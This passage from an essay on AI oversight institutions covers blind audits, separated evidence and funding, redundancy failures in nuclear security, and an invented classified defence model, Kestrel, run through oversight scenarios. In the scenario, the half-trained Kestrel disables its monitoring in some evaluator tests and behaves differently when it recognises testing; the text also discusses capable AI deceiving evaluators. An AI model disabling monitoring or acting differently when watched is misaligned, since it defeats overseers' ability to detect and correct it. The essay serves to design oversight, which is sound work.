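The last row of the table uses a more lenient rule, which might suit steps that are easy to undo but not a training run.

### Separate evidence, funding and appointments

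A 2026 audit of Google's model Gemini shows how an overseer can get evidence that the developer cannot influence. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how the auditing organisation AVERI tested Gemini on questions that Google could not see. The parties first approved the test code. The encrypted questions and model weights then went into a protected part of Google's computers, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the results of its run. Google therefore could not prepare the model for the questions, and AVERI could not copy the weights. Google received a confidential report, but nobody published a safety score. An approval body that used this method would also have to confirm that the tested model was the one Google's employees were using.

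Overseers can keep other kinds of evidence separate more easily. One could get computing records from the data centre's owner while another got test results from embedded evaluators, so that a single false log would not mislead both. They should also be wary of sharing tools. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) points out that a shared tool can compromise AI components that are supposed to check one another. Human overseers would face a similar risk if they all used the same AI model to read a developer's logs, especially if the developer had built that model.

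Overseers can also fail together if they depend on the same company for funding. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own capital when they assessed a developer. Insurance, like liability itself, would work poorly for harm too large for anyone to pay for. If the legislature funded overseers through a levy on all developers, no overseer would depend on one company.

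Separate budgets don't help much if the same person appoints every overseer. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* examines proposals modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates American stockbrokers. FINRA requires public governors to outnumber industry representatives, but the board's priorities could still shift gradually if the public governors' own interests change. Splitting appointments among a president, the legislature and a scientific academy would make it harder for one group to control every overseer, though all three might still choose people from the same small profession.

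### Sagan's warning about extra safeguards

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. More guards can share a hidden weakness, and each new guard might be an insider who helps attackers. Guards may also be less careful because they expect their colleagues to notice anything important. Managers who feel well protected may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

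The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 shows how hidden links and risk-taking can combine. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber seals. The manufacturer's case for launching in cold weather included the claim that the second seal would work if the first failed, but the cold stiffened both seals.

An AI developer could make the same mistake if it trained a riskier model because three agencies would review it, while each agency assumed that the others had checked the dangerous parts. Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, accepted that such effects were possible but questioned their size. Sagan had illustrated shirking with guards whose effectiveness was 75 per cent when working alone and fell by 15 percentage points for every colleague added. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) tried less severe assumptions. The table gives the chance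 that at least one guard succeeds.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per colleague | Each loses 15% of effectiveness per colleague | Each loses 5% of effectiveness per colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, adding a third guard slightly reduces security and six guards are useless, while under the mildest assumption each added guard helps a little. Bunn found no public data to show which assumption is most realistic, though he thought it implausible that six guards would stop trying entirely. A larger force also allows a site to require two people for any task in which one traitor could cause a catastrophe. An AI company could likewise require two people to copy model weights or switch off monitoring.

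Ghaffarzadegan later simulated a simple security system in *How a System Backfires* (2008) and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared weaknesses could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made that effect worse. Greater risk-taking did not backfire on its own, but it left the system more exposed to a shared weakness.

Bunn's most useful suggestion is to collect data from mock attacks. AI overseers could do this by planting faults in applications without telling the reviewers which ones. Suppose two bodies review 50 applications with one planted fault each, and each body misses ten. If their mistakes were independent, they would miss about two of the same faults. If they miss seven of the same faults, they share a blind spot, and adding a third body with the same training would do little to fix it.

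### When no overseer understands the system

All these arrangements assume that somebody outside the developer can understand the evidence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) considers a hypothetical superintelligent AI with limited authority over people. Rost assesses that authority against six requirements, including accountability and the ability to correct it or shut it down, and finds that it fails four for structural reasons. Rost thinks better institutions might repair two of these failures, but that the other two require new political theory.

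Existing institutions can check experts who know more than they do. For example, a legislature may understand monetary policy less well than a central bank, but it can see whether inflation has risen and change the bank's mandate. If the expert were a superintelligence, the legislature would struggle to judge its record, a court would struggle to tell whether it had acted arbitrarily, and the people who controlled its off switch would struggle to know when to use it. Rost argues that these checks start to degrade together because they all depend on the same capacity for oversight.

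Rost writes about an AI that governs, but the argument also applies to approving very capable models. A system that can deceive the best evaluators can probably deceive the agency and judge who rely on them. However, an inspector can count chips or confirm that a computer has no network connection without knowing how the model works. These physical checks would be valuable as a separate kind of evidence, at least until someone connected the model to the outside world.

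### Kestrel: an invented classified programme

Suppose a company is building a model called Kestrel to defend military networks, under a classified contract with the defence department. The law gives the programme five overseers or sources of information:

- A five-member commission has to approve training and internal use. The president chooses three members and the legislature two.
- Six embedded evaluators, whom a scientific academy appoints and a levy pays for, can halt work for 72 hours.
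- A legislative committee, half from each party, has cleared technical staff. Any two members can ask a judge to extend a halt.
- A judge with security clearance can hear the evaluators as well as the company.
- A public register lists the programme's existence and every formal decision about it.

The register follows Rosenbacke and colleagues' rule that officials may classify the content of a decision record but never its existence.

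| Event | Who learns of it | Who can stop it, and how fast | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training request | Commission and evaluators the same day, committee within a day | Commission, before training starts | The application and the decision, once made |
| Disputed test | Evaluators at once, commission within an hour, committee within a day | Evaluators within minutes, then commission | After 90 days, that a halt took place and how long it lasted |
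| Emergency override | Commission, committee and judge when it begins | Judge within hours if the use exceeds its stated purpose, otherwise it ends after 72 hours | Within 30 days, that an official used the override |
| Leak | Everyone, from a newspaper | Commission, within a day | Within 48 hours, whether the main claim is true |

On 1 March, the company asks the commission for permission to train Kestrel. If the commission does not decide within 30 days, the request is denied. The evaluators check the building's security and find that three contractors can copy the weights without a second person present. The commission approves the run on 27 March, on condition that the company fixes this and lets the evaluators test the model halfway through training.

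In July, the half-trained model disables its monitoring in 6 of the evaluators' 200 tests. The company ran 1,000 tests of its own and saw no such behaviour. Chance cannot plausibly explain the difference, because if the true rate were 3 per cent, the probability of seeing nothing in 1,000 tests would be 0.97¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 6 in 100 trillion. The evaluators halt training, and the commission extends the halt while a second laboratory examines both sets of tests. After 11 days the laboratory finds that the company's instructions had made it obvious to the model that it was being tested. The company spends three weeks retraining the model, and the commission lets the run resume.

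In November, foreign hackers attack the computers that control the electricity grid, and the defence secretary wants to use Kestrel before the commission has approved it. An emergency power lets the secretary do this for 72 hours, for a stated purpose and with complete logs. An extension needs the consent of both the commission and the judge. The American government currently has cruder tools, which an article in War on the Rocks describes as emergency export controls and closed-door pressure. The article proposes a review agency with purpose-built emergency powers.

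The attack ends within two days. But the department has put a copy of Kestrel on its own computers, where no evaluators work, and the copy keeps running after the deadline. On the fifth day past it, an engineer tells a newspaper. The commission orders the department to shut the copy down, which it does that evening. The public learns that the override had expired and the model was still in use, but not how Kestrel finds intruders. The committee then extends the evaluators' access to any building that holds a copy.

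#### With a captured commission

Now suppose that three of the five commissioners expect well-paid jobs at the company. They approve the training request in nine days and ignore the warning about the contractors. The committee's staff read the evaluators' objection the next day, but nothing has gone wrong yet and the judge has no order to extend. Training starts and produces weights that are poorly secured. This is the most serious failure in the second version, because if the weights are stolen, later intervention cannot undo the theft.

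The dispute over the test turns out better when the institutions are combined. The evaluators halt training for 72 hours, and the commission declines to extend the halt because it accepts the company's result. Two committee members go to the judge, who orders a three-week halt and sends the question to a second laboratory. The judge can do this without knowing which test is right, because the results conflict and the commission has not explained why. After 90 days, the register shows that the evaluators objected and the commission overruled them, which gives journalists a reason to ask where the commissioners will work next.

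If the commission had appointed and paid the evaluators, it could have replaced them with people who did not object. There would then have been no halt to extend and no dissent for the committee to read, although the arrangement would still have appeared to include several checks.

#### With a government that is the wrongdoer

In the third version, the president's aides want Kestrel to search the private messages of opposition candidates five weeks before an election. The defence secretary declares an emergency and says the target is a foreign spy ring. The president dismisses the commissioners who ask questions and revokes the evaluators' security clearances. A precedent makes this plausible. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* (2024) recommended the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which examines secret counterterrorism programmes, as a model for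 overseeing AI. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed three of the board's members, which left it without a quorum.

The company may not know what the department is doing with its copy. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that government contracts often forbid companies from keeping any usage data. As an example of the human refusals that AI could remove, it cites several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024.

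Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of government AI use and automatic warnings to a court or legislative committee. With such a system, the judge and all committee members would learn within minutes that Kestrel was reading candidates' messages. The department could cut the connection, but the law could treat missing logs as grounds for an immediate order to stop. Two opposition members could bring the case, even if the president's party had half the seats.

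The judge might issue an order within a day, but the department could ignore it. A technical lock would make the order harder to ignore. Kestrel's computers could require new keys from the judge and the committee every 72 hours, and shut down without them. Engineers with control of the building could probably defeat the lock eventually, but the president would need their help, and any of them might refuse or tell someone. The lock works mainly by increasing the number of people who have to take part in defying the order.

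The public register would show an emergency override, and the dismissals would be hard to hide, but voters might still not learn about the searches before the election. The US Constitution protects legislators from prosecution for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read part of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. A committee member could likewise reveal whom Kestrel was searching without disclosing how it worked.
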